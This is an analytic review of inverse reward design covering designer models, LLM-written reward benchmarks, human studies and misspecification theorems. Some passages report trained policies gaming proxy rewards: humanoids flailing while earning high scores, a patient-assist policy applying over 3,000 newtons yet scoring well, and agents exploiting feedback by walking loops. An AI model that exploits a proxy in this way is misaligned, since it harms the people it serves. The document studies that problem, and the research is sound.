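*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* found little sign that later versions of a reward are better evidence of the aim than earlier ones. Most of the generated rewards are weighted sums, and later rounds mainly adjust the coefficients. The benchmark measured how far each round's best reward was from the reference reward supplied with the task, using a distance that ignores potential-based shaping. This distance is zero for rewards with the same optimal policies and about 0.7 for unrelated ones. On ten robot-arm tasks, the average distance was between 0.2 and 0.3, and it rose slightly over five rounds for all four methods tested. It fell significantly in only 1 of 40 combinations of method and task, and rose in 10. Rewards closer to the reference didn't produce better policies. The reference is also a hand-written proxy,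 so moving away from it isn't necessarily a mistake, but the first version of a reward was about as good a guide to it as the last.

The order of the search also made little difference on many of these tasks. Eureka can write 16 candidate rewards at once and keep the best, which is exactly a choice from a known candidate set, or it can write one and revise it 15 times. The results were about the same on seven of the ten robot-arm tasks, but writing everything at once did worst on three harder ones. The simpler choice model may therefore be adequate where most first attempts succeed, and the search becomes important where they don't.

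Even a perfect model of the search would recover only the score that guided it. To see how well such scores match what people want, two of the benchmark's developers rated 257 video clips of trained policies without knowing which method had produced them. They judged whether the robot had completed the task and whether it had done so as they expected. Their completion ratings agreed well with the benchmark score on the robot-arm tasks (a rank correlation of 0.78), but less well for robots that assist patients (0.36) and humanoid robots (0.26). Nine of the 67 humanoid policies earned more than 75% of the reference reward, yet the raters found all nine unnatural. The exact correlations are uncertain because there were only two raters, who knew the purpose of the study, but those nine humanoids flailed so frantically that few people would judge their movement natural.

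Replacing the score with a model that watches videos doesn't solve the problem. On poor policies, such a judge agreed with the benchmark score about as well as the human raters did, but on the best policies its average error nearly doubled, to about 0.42 on a scale from zero to one. In the Boltzmann model, a search with this judge has a lower β among good rewards than among bad ones, so the search's final choice between two good rewards is weak evidence.

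The scores miss some serious problems. One policy for scratching a patient's itch scored well on the reference reward but at one point pressed on the patient's arm with more than 3,000 newtons of force, enough to cause severe pain. However its reward treated force, that was enough to produce a good score. A robot that used this reward to infer how much force the designer would accept would have learned only how much force was compatible with a good score.

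## What if the designer wrote down what matters instead of tuning behaviour?

Nearly all the designers so far have judged a reward by the behaviour it produces. But a designer can also set the numbers directly, because she knows roughly what each thing is worth to her. Every number is then evidence about her aims, even one that doesn't affect the robot's behaviour in the garden where she tests it, such as the zero for lava.

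### True weights plus noise

In the simplest model of this kind, the designer knows her true weights and writes them down with some error. Krasheninnikov and colleagues use it as a baseline for their own method. Each weight gets an independent, normally distributed error with standard deviation σ:

P(proxy | true reward) ∝ exp(−d² ÷ 2σ²)

Here d² is the sum of the squared differences between the written weights and the true ones.

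"Length and grass" differs from "length only" by 2 in one weight, and from "length, grass and lava" by 10 in one weight. If σ = 2, the relative likelihoods are 0.61 for "length only", 1 for "length and grass" and 0.000004 for "length, grass and lava". The posterior probabilities, in the same order, are 0.38, 0.62 and about 2 in a million, so the robot crosses the lava.

For a Boltzmann-rational designer who considered only Situation 1, the last two rewards were tied at 0.45, because the lava weight has no effect on any route there. The noise model doesn't include the garden, routes or planning, so it treats a weight that has no effect on the route like any other. The lava weight affects the posterior most, because the candidates differ most in that weight. The two models also give different posteriors for "length only", which had 0.10 under the Boltzmann model. Writing −2 instead of 0 is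 a small error in the weight, but it sends the robot along a different route.

| σ | Length only | Length and grass | Length, grass and lava |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.12 | 0.88 | below 0.001 |
| 2 | 0.38 | 0.62 | below 0.001 |
| 5 | 0.45 | 0.49 | 0.07 |
| 18 | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.30 |

The robot takes the detour only if σ is about 18 or more. Errors of that size are larger than any weight in the example, and the robot then learns almost nothing about grass from the proxy either.

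The noise model takes little compute, because the normalising constant is the same for every true reward and nobody has to plan under alternative proxies. It also treats the weights the designer wrote as direct evidence of what matters to her. If she writes −10 for lava, the posterior for "length, grass and lava" is practically 1, whereas the Boltzmann model left it at 0.45. But the posterior also depends on the scale of the weights. Multiplying them all by ten doesn't change the robot's behaviour, yet writing (−10, −20, 0) would lower the posterior for "length only" from 0.38 to below 0.0001.

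The model suits a designer who can estimate how much each feature matters to her, such as a courier firm that knows its hourly expenses and the gardener's bill. It describes forgetting poorly, because it treats a forgotten penalty as a bad estimate of −10. Normally distributed errors almost never produce exactly zero, so even a designer with no objection to lava would write something like 0.7 or −1.3 under this model. An exact zero suggests that she never estimated the weight.

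Krasheninnikov and colleagues also consider a different kind of error, in which each weight has some chance of being corrupted by any amount. Suppose the grass and lava weights each have a 20% chance of corruption, and a corrupted weight takes the other value among the three candidates. The posterior is then 0.17, 0.67 and 0.17. The probability of "Length, grass and lava" rises from 2 in a million to one in six, because a large penalty is now as likely to be lost as a small one.

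Ignoring behaviour can also leave an agent too uncertain. Krasheninnikov and colleagues combined two rewards that both led an agent to bake a cake in a simulated kitchen. One gave cake a weight of 1 and the other about 0.1. Under the noise model with σ = 1 for both, the true weight has a mean of 0.55 and a standard deviation of 0.71, so there is a 22% chance that it is negative. An agent that was reluctant to give up other uses for the flour did not bake, although both rewards favoured baking.

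### Scoring states one at a time

A designer may also use each number to grade a state, without considering how an agent will behave when it adds up the grades. Booth and colleagues found this was common among the 30 experts they watched designing rewards for the Hungry Thirsty animal. Judging by what the experts said while working, 83% compared how good the states were, but only 30% mentioned how rewards accumulate or how often the agent would visit a state.

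Participant P25 reasoned that the animal is best off when it is neither hungry nor thirsty, and gave that state a reward of 1. Being both hungry and thirsty was worst, at −1. P25 also thought thirst was worse than hunger, and gave 0.3 to being only hungry and −0.35 to being only thirsty. In the usual notation, the reward is [−1.0, 0.3, −0.35, 1.0].

Under this reward, the best policy is to stay at the water and keep drinking. Suppose the food is nine steps from the water, the longest distance in P25's grid. An animal that arrives at the food without thirst eats about ten meals before it gets thirsty again, which earns 8.65 points. It then loses 9 points walking back to the water hungry and thirsty. If it stays at the water instead, it collects 0.3 points whenever it is not thirsty.

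A Boltzmann-rational designer who wanted the animal fed would be very unlikely to write a reward under which it never eats. If we assume P25 was Boltzmann-rational, we conclude that P25 wanted the animal to drink. If we instead assume P25 was scoring states, we read the numbers as a ranking, with "neither" at the top and "both" at the bottom.

That is closer to what P25 said, but the middle of the ranking is still puzzling. It puts a hungry animal without thirst above a fed, thirsty one, although only the latter currently meets the goal of keeping the animal fed. The order makes sense if P25 was grading the animal's prospects. Next to the food, a hungry animal without thirst can eat at once, but a thirsty one must first walk to the water and back. In reinforcement learning, a state's value is the reward an agent can expect from that state onwards. P25's numbers put the four states in the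 order of their values for a designer who cares only about meals. Reading the numbers as values therefore recovers the right aim, whereas reading them as rewards gives a wrong one. The same four numbers would not have changed the optimal policy if they had been used as potentials, added to a plain reward for meals in the way that Ng, Harada and Russell prescribe.

A ranking also contains less information than a reward. If the delivery robot reads "length and grass" as a ranking of surfaces, it learns that dirt is better than grass, which rules out "length only". It does not learn whether avoiding two grass cells is worth walking three extra cells. The proxy also ranks lava equal to dirt, but this is informative only if the designer ranked lava. A designer listing the surfaces in Situation 1 would not have done so, because there is no lava there.

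State scoring doesn't always lead to a bad reward. Of the 30 participants, 25 weighed the goodness of states and 25 submitted a reward that worked in the easy layouts, so at least 20 did both. Knowing that rewards accumulate didn't always prevent mistakes either. Participant P23 warned that a positive reward when the animal was hungry but not thirsty was "not the way to go", because the animal would collect points at the water. But P23 also submitted the reward from the previous section, which has this fault in the hard layout.

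### Praise relative to expectations

People who give feedback while an agent learns seem to think in a similar way. Booth and colleagues cite Knox and Stone's earlier finding that non-experts who trained agents with feedback also paid little attention to how rewards add up. Jeon and colleagues cite evidence that people reward and punish a robot based on how well it does compared with what they expected. This feedback resembles what reinforcement learning researchers call an advantage, which is how much better an action is than the agent's usual one.

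Jeon and colleagues model praise and punishment as a choice between two trajectories. Praising the robot means choosing the trajectory it took, and punishing it means choosing the one the person expected. The person chooses between them by the Boltzmann formula. If the delivery robot's designer expected the grass route in Situation 1 and praises the robot for taking the dirt route, the posterior probabilities at β = 1 are 0.06, 0.47 and 0.47. If she expected the dirt route, the two options are identical and her praise carries no information.

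A written reward can also contain advantages, which score each action against the best one available. In the lecture slides *How to Specify Aligned Reinforcement Learning Problems*, Knox considers an agent that should reach a goal on a grid as fast as possible. The plain reward is −1 per step. A designer might instead give 0 for a step towards the goal and −1 for any other step. An agent that maximises this reward still takes a shortest path. But the reward now depends on the designer's opinion about which way to go, so it is wrong if someone moves the goal or if she misjudged a direction.

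An advantage also depends on the agent's usual behaviour, which changes as it learns. A trainer can praise a step less once the agent takes it reliably, but a designer has to fix her numbers beforehand. To interpret those numbers as advantages, we would need to know which behaviour she was comparing against.

### Rewards as messages

A trainer who praises each correct step may expect the learner to understand the praise as a comment on that step. In *Teaching with Rewards and Punishments*, Ho, Littman and colleagues (2015) tested this with 39 people who trained virtual dogs to follow a path to a house and keep out of the garden. Participants watched one step at a time and responded on a scale from a mild shock (−1) to a few treats (+1).

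Of the 39 participants, 36 gave feedback that a dog could exploit by walking in a loop, along the path and back through the garden, without entering the house. The six steps of the loop earned 1.20 points on average. Participants could have foreseen this, since 92% thought a dog would prefer two scoldings followed by four praises to nothing. One group of 17 marked each step as right or wrong. Another 17 rewarded the dog for being on the path even when it was walking away from the house, much as P25 graded states. Only one person gave feedback suited to a dog that maximises reward.

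In a second experiment, 37 people trained one dog that improved over eight simulated days. They gave smaller rewards for correct steps as it improved, as people would if they praised relative to expectations. But the rewards stayed positive even after the dog was behaving perfectly, when a pure advantage would have been zero. On the last day the dog walked the loop, and 24 of the 37 people still gave it more reward than punishment.

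Ho, Cushman and colleagues also let people train real learning algorithms in a longer paper, *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements*. Some algorithms maximised the feedback, while others used Bayes' rule to infer which behaviour the trainer was aiming for. People were strongly biased towards using feedback as a signal. Sarin, Ho and colleagues (2021) found something similar for punishment in *Punishment is Organized around Principles of Communicative Inference*. People expected a harmless punishment to work as well as a harmful one if it communicated the message. If designers think about penalties this way, the size of a penalty may reveal little about how much they mind what it penalises.

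The delivery robot's designer created the same kind of loop when she gave the robot three points for every step towards its destination. A robot that maximises these points walks back and forth, whereas one that treats them as comments on its steps delivers the parcel. It is less clear how far the experiments with dogs apply to her, because a dog trainer reacts to one step at a time, while a reward designer writes a general rule for an agent she usually knows is a maximiser. The expert study suggests that knowing this helps less than one might hope.

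### A designer who expects interpretation

Linguists and psychologists model such communication with the rational speech acts framework, which describes the reasoning behind "some of the apples are red". Sumers and colleagues set it out in three steps. A literal listener knows only the conventional meaning of the words. A speaker chooses words that would make this listener believe the truth. A pragmatic listener considers what the speaker would have said in each possible case and uses Bayes' rule to infer how likely each case is.

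To apply this to reward design, suppose that a penalty in the proxy means "I mind this" and that a missing penalty means nothing either way. "Length only" is then literally compatible with all three true rewards, "length and grass" with the two that penalise grass, and "length, grass and lava" only with itself. The designer writes each proxy with a probability proportional to

(probability that a literal robot would give her true reward)^β

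If she minds lava, the three proxies would lead a literal robot to give her true reward a probability of 1/3, 1/2 and 1. At β = 1, she therefore writes "length and grass" with probability (1/2) ÷ (1/3 + 1/2 + 1), or 0.27. If she minds only grass, the corresponding numbers are 1/3, 1/2 and 0, and she writes it with probability 0.6. If she wants "length only", she never writes it. These probabilities give the first row of the table:

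| β | Length only | Length and grass | Length, grass and lava |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.69 | 0.31 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.79 | 0.21 |
| 5 | 0 | 0.97 | 0.03 |
| Limit as β grows | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The bottom row is the literal reading. A careful teacher who minded lava would have said so, and this one didn't, so the robot can take her reward literally. This holds even though Situation 1 contains no lava because, as Sumers and colleagues point out, speakers can mention things that are not physically present.

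The conclusion depends on the designer having thought of lava and had a way to penalise it. Otherwise, "length and grass" was the most informative proxy she could write, and the last two rewards are tied at 0.5 for every β. If half of all designers are in this position, a robot that assumes β = 5 gives "length, grass and lava" a probability of 0.34 and takes the detour. So the robot has to estimate how likely the designer was to overlook something, even if she is an excellent teacher.

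Jeon and colleagues note that reward-rational choice, applied to language, is equivalent to the rational speech acts model, and inverse reward design has the same structure. The models differ in the designer's objective. The teacher wants the robot to hold true beliefs about her wishes, while the Boltzmann-rational designer wants it to behave well in her garden, whatever it believes.

The mushroom experiment by Sumers and colleagues gives some evidence of which objective people have. Participants could advise a tourist by stating a number for a feature, much like a weight in a reward function. Someone who cared only about the tourist's harvest would often do best to exaggerate, such as by saying that spots are worth +2 when they are worth +1. Participants regularly chose the true number even though the false one would have earned the tourist more. Interpreting the advice pragmatically also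 helped mainly with instructions to pick a certain mushroom, and much less with these numerical descriptions. These results favour taking stated numbers fairly literally. But the participants had learned the true value of every feature before giving advice, while a reward designer has no list of true values to copy.

### Mistaking a tuner for a teacher

If the robot can't tell whether a designer was teaching or just getting the behaviour right, it may matter which way it errs. Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, studied the question for demonstrations. They call a person literal if she simply pursues her goal and pedagogic if she acts so as to reveal it, and they name each robot after the person it expects. (Their literal robot still uses Bayes' rule, so it does not correspond to the literal reading of a proxy.)

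They prove that the pair of a pedagogic robot and a literal human does worst of the four possible pairs, or at best ties for last. The proof is short:

- With a pedagogic human, the pedagogic robot does at least as well as the literal robot, because it is the best response to her.
- With a literal robot, the pedagogic human does at least as well as the literal human, because she has adapted her behaviour to that robot.
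- With a literal human, the literal robot does at least as well as the pedagogic robot, because it is the best response to her.

The result covers any situation in which human and robot share the same payoff, so we can try it on the delivery robot. Suppose that the three true rewards are equally common. One kind of designer, the tuner, is a perfectly rational version of the Boltzmann designer and considers only Situation 1. The other kind, the teacher, always writes her true reward. The robot then meets lava in Situation 2 and loses the following number of points on average:

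| | Designer is a teacher | Designer is a tuner |
|---|---|---|
| Robot assumes a teacher | 0 | 1.67 |
| Robot assumes a tuner | 1 | 1 |

A robot that assumes the designer is a tuner sometimes takes a needless detour, but if it wrongly assumes the designer is a teacher, it sometimes drives through lava that the designer wants it to avoid.

The theorem identifies the worst mismatch, but the robot's best assumption also depends on how common teachers are and how bad a mistake would be. In this example, assuming a teacher is better on average than assuming a tuner once more than 40% of designers are teachers. If lava were ten times as bad, with a weight of −100, the share would have to be above 94%.

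Milli and Dragan then used data from 60 people who had demonstrated routes across a grid of coloured tiles. Each of the three colours was either safe or carried a penalty, so there were eight possible rewards, and the robot had to guess which one the person had. Some participants knew that another person would learn from their route. As the theorem predicts, the pedagogic robot did significantly worse with literal people than the literal robot did with pedagogic people. The literal robot was slightly more accurate even with people who were trying to teach, though not significantly.

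One reason is that people who are asked to teach don't always do so. The pedagogic model fit better than the literal model for only 70% of them. When Milli and Dragan simulated such a mixture, the pedagogic robot's accuracy fell to 90%, while the literal robot's hardly changed. This explains only part of the gap, so the rest must come from other ways real teaching differs from the model. That fits the remark in *Using Machine Teaching to Investigate Human Assumptions when Teaching Reinforcement Learners* (2020) that people do not teach as ideal Bayesian agents.

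Giving the pedagogic robot a more realistic mixture of the two models did not make it more accurate. Milli and Dragan prove that one model can predict what people do better than another and still be worse for inferring what they want. Inference depends on how the probability of an action differs between goals, and a model can get the overall frequencies of actions right while getting those differences wrong. A designer model that accurately predicts the proxies people write could therefore still mislead a robot about their aims.

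### Helping designers to write what they mean

If the numbers in a reward are supposed to mean something, designers need a way to check them that doesn't depend on one agent's behaviour. Two papers from 2026 offer such checks, using a person's preferences between trajectories.

The trajectory alignment coefficient, which dates from 2025, is the summary number that some participants in the Lunar Lander study of Muslimani and colleagues could see. If there are no ties, it depends only on how many pairs of trajectories the reward ranks as the person does:

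(agreeing pairs − disagreeing pairs) ÷ all pairs

Suppose the delivery robot's designer wants it to avoid lava, has written the reward "length and grass", and compares the grass, dirt and lava routes. Her reward correctly ranks dirt above grass, but wrongly ranks lava above both. One pair is ranked correctly and two are not, so the coefficient is (1 − 2) ÷ 3, or −0.33, and she learns that something is wrong without training a robot. If her clips come only from Situation 1, there is one pair, the coefficient is 1, and she doesn't discover the missing lava penalty. She therefore still has to anticipate the situations that matter, but when choosing clips rather than test environments.

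Participants who saw the coefficient reported 30% lower mental workload, but they still adjusted the weights dozens of times. Muslimani and colleagues therefore developed Soft-TAC, which replaces the count of agreeing pairs with a smooth function so that a program can adjust the reward automatically. In three simulated control tasks, the resulting rewards worked as well as or better than those from the standard training method. In the racing game Gran Turismo 7, they reproduced the differences between preferred driving styles more clearly.

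A perfect coefficient guarantees only that the reward puts the compared trajectories in the right order. Knox gives an example in which a successful drive scores 10, staying parked scores 0 and a crash scores −50. The order is right, but a 90% chance of success with a 10% chance of a crash has an expected score of 4. An agent would therefore choose that gamble over staying parked, although most people would not. Comparisons between single trajectories can't reveal this fault, and a robot that infers a designer's attitude to risk from such a reward would be drawing a conclusion the reward doesn't support.

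Shi and Knox (2026), in *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions*, start with a description of the task in words. The designer lists her objectives and asks why each one matters until she reaches what they call fundamental objectives. For instance, she may want to avoid traffic because it saves time. She then finds measurable outcomes that represent these objectives, such as trip duration in seconds.

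The "why" questions could help with things nobody thought of. If the delivery robot's designer asks why she wants to keep it off the grass, she may answer that she doesn't want it to damage the garden, and then realise that she doesn't want the robot damaged either. A penalty for repair costs would cover lava even if she never thought of lava, provided the robot can predict those costs.

The next step in the framework removes redundant outcomes. The designer draws a diagram of which outcomes cause which, and an algorithm picks the minimum-cost set that covers every outcome she cares about. An outcome is covered if it is in the set or if all of its direct causes are covered.

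Finally, the designer sets the weights by answering questions about invented pairs of trajectories, such as whether she would rather have the robot cross one grass cell or walk five extra cells. Each answer rules out part of the remaining range of weights, and the algorithm chooses questions that cut this range roughly in half. The number of questions grows in proportion to the number of weights, multiplied by a logarithm that increases slowly with the desired precision. Because the trajectories are invented, the questions can include lava before any robot has encountered it. The menus of Mindermann and colleagues could not do this because they relied on behaviour in the training environment.

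Shi and Knox see an advantage in the fact that the answers can never contradict one another, because each new question concerns a choice that the earlier answers left open. But for the same reason, the procedure can't detect a mistake. If the designer answers one question wrongly, her true weights drop out of the range and no later question brings them back.

A robot that knew a reward came from this procedure could treat the weights as exchange rates the designer had considered. It would still have to be careful with missing terms. Lava might be absent because she doesn't mind it, because she never thought of it, or because the algorithm left it out as redundant with another term.

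## How have these models been tested against real designers?

To test a designer model, we need people whose aims we know and the rewards they wrote. The main experiments on inverse reward design differ in how close they come to this:

| Experiment | Who wrote the rewards | Where the true reward came from | Main measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hadfield-Menell and colleagues | Nobody (random or fixed weights) | The experimenters | Runs that entered lava |
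| Mindermann and colleagues | A program using the Boltzmann formula | A random draw | Regret in new environments |
| He and Dragan, simulation | A program using the Boltzmann formula | The experimenters | Regret in new environments |
| *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* | Online participants | The experimenters, who displayed the behaviour it produces | Time, regret and ease of use |
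| He and Dragan, expert study | 14 robotics experts | The experts' own preferences | Broken driving rules |

### Simulated designers

In Lavaland, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues drew the proxy uniformly at random when the robot had a feature for each type of terrain. When the terrain types were hidden, they used fixed weights of 1 for the target, 0.1 for dirt and −0.2 for grass. A random proxy is unrelated to anyone's aims, so it corresponds to a designer with β = 0, although the robot assumed a competent one. This mismatch did little harm because the experiment only counted visits to lava. The training maps had no lava, so lava's weight stayed uncertain whatever weight the robot inferred for grass. The experiment shows that the method can detect which parts of the reward a training environment leaves undetermined, an ability that doesn't depend on how people choose rewards.

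Mindermann and colleagues generated their simulated designers' answers with the Boltzmann formula at β = 0.5, then gave the program the same formula and the same β. This is a reasonable way to test whether the method works if its model is right, and how many questions it needs. But the results don't show whether real designers behave as the formula predicts. Mindermann and colleagues wanted to follow up with user studies, and they warn that β may need to be tuned for each application.

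He and Dragan used different values of β for the designer and the robot. Their simulated designer had a β of 0.1 divided by the number of environments, because with a constant β her proxies quickly approached the true reward. The robot assumed β = 1. In the delivery robot example, a designer who minds lava and considers both situations would have a β of 0.05 by the same formula, and would write "length and grass" 30% of the time. A robot that assumes β = 1 would assign that choice a probability of only 0.09%.

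In one driving task, the simulated car lost less reward when it acted on the inferred reward than when it followed the latest proxy, even though the simulated designer was far less careful than the method assumes. The method therefore seems to tolerate such a designer, at least in this task. The simulated designer still followed the Boltzmann formula, so the simulation did not test other kinds of error, such as forgetting that a feature exists or copying a penalty from an old template.

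### Participants who reproduced a route

*Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* tested more people. In the first study, 30 online participants used sliders to set the weights for different terrains in five gridworlds, small maps made of square cells. Every participant first wrote a separate reward for each world, then a single reward for all five, so practice may have helped with the single reward. A program combined the separate rewards by inverse reward design and planned with the average of the posterior. The experimenters measured its regret in 100 new worlds.

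In the second study, 60 participants designed rewards for a robot arm that moved around a person, a vase and a table. They set four weights, one each for the distance from the robot's hand to the person's head, the person's torso, the vase and the table. This time the experimenters varied which method came first.

Averaged over both studies, separate rewards took 51.4% less time and led to 69.8% less regret. Participants also found them easier to design, with ratings 84.6% higher on average.

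In three follow-up studies with 80 participants each, dividing the task had a smaller advantage, taking 25.7% less time and producing 43.6% less regret. The advantage was greatest when each world contained three or four of the five terrains. Both methods were easy with only two terrains, while with all five, participants had to balance every weight in every world, so dividing the task helped little.

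Another follow-up varied how many weight settings would produce the desired route. Worlds with fewer such settings took participants longer but led to lower regret. Inverse reward design predicts the lower regret, because a reward that produces the right route is stronger evidence of the true reward when few other rewards would produce that route.

These results are less informative about how people choose rewards because of how participants learned what to aim for. The experimenters needed a known true reward to calculate regret, so they showed participants the route that this reward produces and asked them to write a reward that would reproduce it. Because participants knew which route was right but not why, they couldn't write down what mattered to them and had to judge a reward by its behaviour. The Boltzmann model assumes that designers judge rewards this way, and a test of the model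 should examine that assumption.

Participants also couldn't tell how many points a mistake would lose. Someone who sees the delivery robot's dirt route in Situation 1 and has to reproduce it doesn't know whether the grass route would lose two points or two hundred. She therefore has no reason to be more careful in the second case, although the Boltzmann formula predicts that she would be. The paper acknowledges that real designers have to come up with the desired behaviour themselves, and explains that showing it to participants kept them from interpreting the task in different ways.

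One comparison in the gridworld study tested the inference on rewards that people wrote. The experimenters used each participant's single reward in two ways, taking it literally and treating it as evidence about the true reward. Treating it as evidence led to lower regret, though separate rewards led to even lower regret.

This result also favours the Boltzmann model over the noise model from the previous section, in which a designer writes down her true weights with random errors. With a flat prior, a robot that used the noise model would plan with the written weights unchanged, so it would do no better than a literal one. The Boltzmann model's advantage is unsurprising, though, because it is based on behaviour and participants had only behaviour to judge by. For the five separate rewards, the noise model would average the written weights, and the paper doesn't report how well that would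 work.

### Experts with their own preferences

The expert study by He and Dragan is closer to ordinary reward design, because the 14 participants decided for themselves how the car should drive. All were robotics experts from He and Dragan's institution. The car had to merge into the leftmost of three lanes, past two other cars and two traffic cones. Participants weighted six features: speed, control effort, position in the lane, and distance from other cars, obstacles and the edges of the road.

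The experts had ten minutes to learn the features. They then designed rewards over four rounds with each of three ways to pick the next environment: the most informative one, the most crowded one or a random one. Their cars broke the fewest driving rules with the most informative environments (see the section on trial and error). The experts also rated their own cars' driving in the proposed environments, and found more to criticise in the informative ones than in the crowded ones.

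Nobody knew the experts' true rewards, so He and Dragan couldn't calculate regret. They instead used seven rules, which covered speeding, driving too slowly, harsh control, hitting a car, hitting an obstacle, leaving the road and entering the wrong lane. The rules were the same for every expert and left out some bad driving, such as tailgating, so a car that broke few of them could still fail to drive as a particular expert wanted.

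The study could have tested the designer model more directly. Before each round, the model assigns a probability to every reward the expert might write next. It would be evidence for the model if the experts mostly wrote rewards it had given a high probability, but the paper doesn't report whether they did.

The two user studies illustrate a general difficulty. Experimenters who choose the true reward can measure how well a robot recovers it, but they have to convey it to the designer, which affects how she works. If the designer pursues her own aims, the experimenters have no known reward to compare with the robot's estimate.

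Two more recent studies asked practitioners to satisfy someone else's preferences. In the Lunar Lander study by Muslimani and colleagues, one author acted as the expert and picked the better landing in each of 148 pairs of video clips. Participants saw 15 of those pairs. In *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025), 11 practitioners chose between ready-made reward functions on behalf of another person. The experimenters knew both the candidate set and the preferences that the choice should satisfy, which is close to ideal for estimating β. However, both studies used their data to evaluate an aid for designers, not to fit a model of how they choose.

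### Has anyone compared designer models on real rewards?

No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have fitted rival designer models to rewards written by people or language models. Recent work is mostly about producing better rewards. For example, Shi and Knox prescribe a procedure for writing rewards but don't model how people write them without it. The closest test on people is still Sumers and colleagues' 2022 mushroom experiment, in which participants gave advice rather than writing complete reward functions.

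Data for testing these models already exist. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* took its reward functions from the collection that Booth and colleagues released after studying 30 experts. The experts all had the same known aim, to keep a simulated animal fed, and the models predict different mistakes. If the experts were Boltzmann-rational, mistakes that make the animal miss more meals should be rarer. If they scored states one at a time, many should give points to a hungry animal for not being thirsty, even when this keeps it from ever eating.

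For language models, one could use the rewards from *RDA* (2026), Lee and colleagues' reward-writing system. The paper compares these rewards with ones that the benchmarks' developers wrote by hand for the same robot tasks. Each task also has a success signal, which could stand in for the shared aim.

Because of Milli and Dragan's proof, the model that best predicts the rewards designers write may not be the best one for inferring their aims, so a good study would also check how often each model recovers the known aim.

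Testing these models requires data from designers whose aims are known. Armstrong and Mindermann showed in 2018 that, given a single set of observations, a preference for simple explanations is not enough to learn both a person's reward and how they choose. Someone who makes a strange choice may have strange wishes or may choose badly, and we can't tell which from the choice alone.

### How much does a wrong model cost?

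Nobody seems to have studied, for written rewards in general, whether a small error in a robot's model of its designer leads to only small errors in the robot's conclusions. But there are precise results for inverse reinforcement learning, where a program infers a reward from behaviour.

Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, consider a program that infers a person's true reward from her policy, but with a wrong assumption about how she turns the reward into the policy. They call the assumption robust to this error if every reward that would produce the observed policy under that assumption is equivalent to the true one. Their weaker standard of equivalence requires the two rewards to have the same optimal policies, and their stronger one requires them to rank all policies in the same order.

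A program that assumes a perfectly optimal person is not robust to any error by either standard. The Boltzmann model meets the weaker standard whenever the person takes every action sometimes and the best actions most often, for instance if she chooses the best action 90% of the time and otherwise acts at random. It meets the stronger standard only if its one mistake is a wrong β.

None of the usual models is robust to a wrong discount factor or to wrong beliefs about what actions lead to. In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024), Skalse and Abate proved that even an arbitrarily small mistake about the discount factor or the environment can lead to a distance of 0.5 between rewards, on a scale where unrelated rewards are about 0.7 apart.

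For example, suppose a robot slips on 10% of its steps along a narrow path. Its owner gets 1,000 points for a safe step and loses 9,000 for a slip, so the path is worth zero to her on average and she is indifferent to it. A program that estimates the slip rate at 11% looks for a reward that would make her indifferent at that rate. One possibility is 1,100 points for a safe step and −8,900 for a slip. At the real rate of 10%, this reward averages 100 points per step, so a robot that maximises it would seek out the path.

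This example requires large rewards that almost cancel out. The theorems show that such errors are possible, not that they are common, and Skalse and Abate note that ruling out some rewards in advance may prevent these errors.

The 2024 paper also finds that small errors in the observed policy can lead to almost any error in the inferred reward under the Boltzmann model or any other continuous model. This is because people who hardly care about the outcome behave almost alike, even if they want opposite things.

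Suppose we divide the weights of "length only" and "length and grass" by 1,000. In Situation 1, a designer with the "length only" reward slightly prefers the grass route, and one with the "length and grass" reward slightly prefers the dirt route. At β = 1, they write "length only" as their proxy 33.38% and 33.29% of the time, respectively, so a tiny error in the observed frequency could make us confuse them. The distance counts confusing them as a serious mistake because it doesn't reflect how strong a person's preferences are. But acting on the wrong reward would lose either designer only 0.002 points in that garden.

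People may not discount the future at a constant rate. Skalse and Abate (2025), in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Agents with Non-Exponential Discounting*, cite evidence that people discount hyperbolically. For example, a reward t steps away might count for 1/(1 + t) of its value. Skalse and Abate describe someone who can lose 1 point by buying a gym membership, then lose 16 by exercising and finally gain 30 from the benefits. In advance, the plan is worth −1 − 8 + 10 = 1, so she buys the membership. At the gym, exercising is worth −16 + 15 = −1, so she goes home. They prove that the behaviour of such people generally doesn't contain enough information to identify the right optimal policy.

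A reward designer might change her mind in the same way. She would reward exercise if she wrote a robot trainer's reward function in advance, but she might remove that reward if she revised the function at the gym. A robot that read both versions could mistake her impatience for a new aim or a corrected error.

### Do these results apply to written rewards?

The results about wrong beliefs should partly carry over. The definitions in Skalse and Abate's 2022 paper apply to anything one can compute from a reward, including the probability that a designer writes each proxy. Their proof for a wrong environment requires only that this probability stays the same when reward moves between an action's possible outcomes without changing the average. A Boltzmann-rational designer meets this condition because she judges a proxy by the average true reward of the behaviour it produces. The owner in the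 slipping example could therefore have been a designer writing rewards for her robot, and the robot could have made the same mistake.

The delivery robot avoids that problem because its three weights can't express a reward that depends on slipping. It still has a problem if it is wrong about the agent its designer had in mind, for example, if she wrote the reward for a robot whose wheels slipped on grass.

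They also show that none of the standard models can guarantee the right optimal policy once the environment changes, even if the model is exactly right. So in the lava example, neither a better model of how the designer chose among proxies for Situation 1 nor more proxies for that situation can break the tie between "length and grass" and "length, grass and lava".

The reassuring result about β is hard to apply because it assumes unlimited data and a program that considers rewards of every size. Suppose a careless designer with β = 0.1 wants "length only" and writes thousands of proxies for Situation 1. She writes "length only" 38% of the time and each of the other two proxies 31% of the time. A robot that assumes β = 5 and considers only our three true rewards becomes certain that she dislikes grass. Designers with β = 5 almost never make mistakes, so the robot favors the true reward that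 implies fewer of them, and 38% of her proxies would be mistakes if she disliked grass, compared with 62% if she wanted "length only".

If the robot also considered smaller versions of each reward, it could divide the weights of "length only" by 50. At β = 5, the resulting reward explains the proportions exactly and ranks the two routes correctly. But a robot with a single proxy has no proportions to explain, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that it will avoid errors caused by a wrong β.
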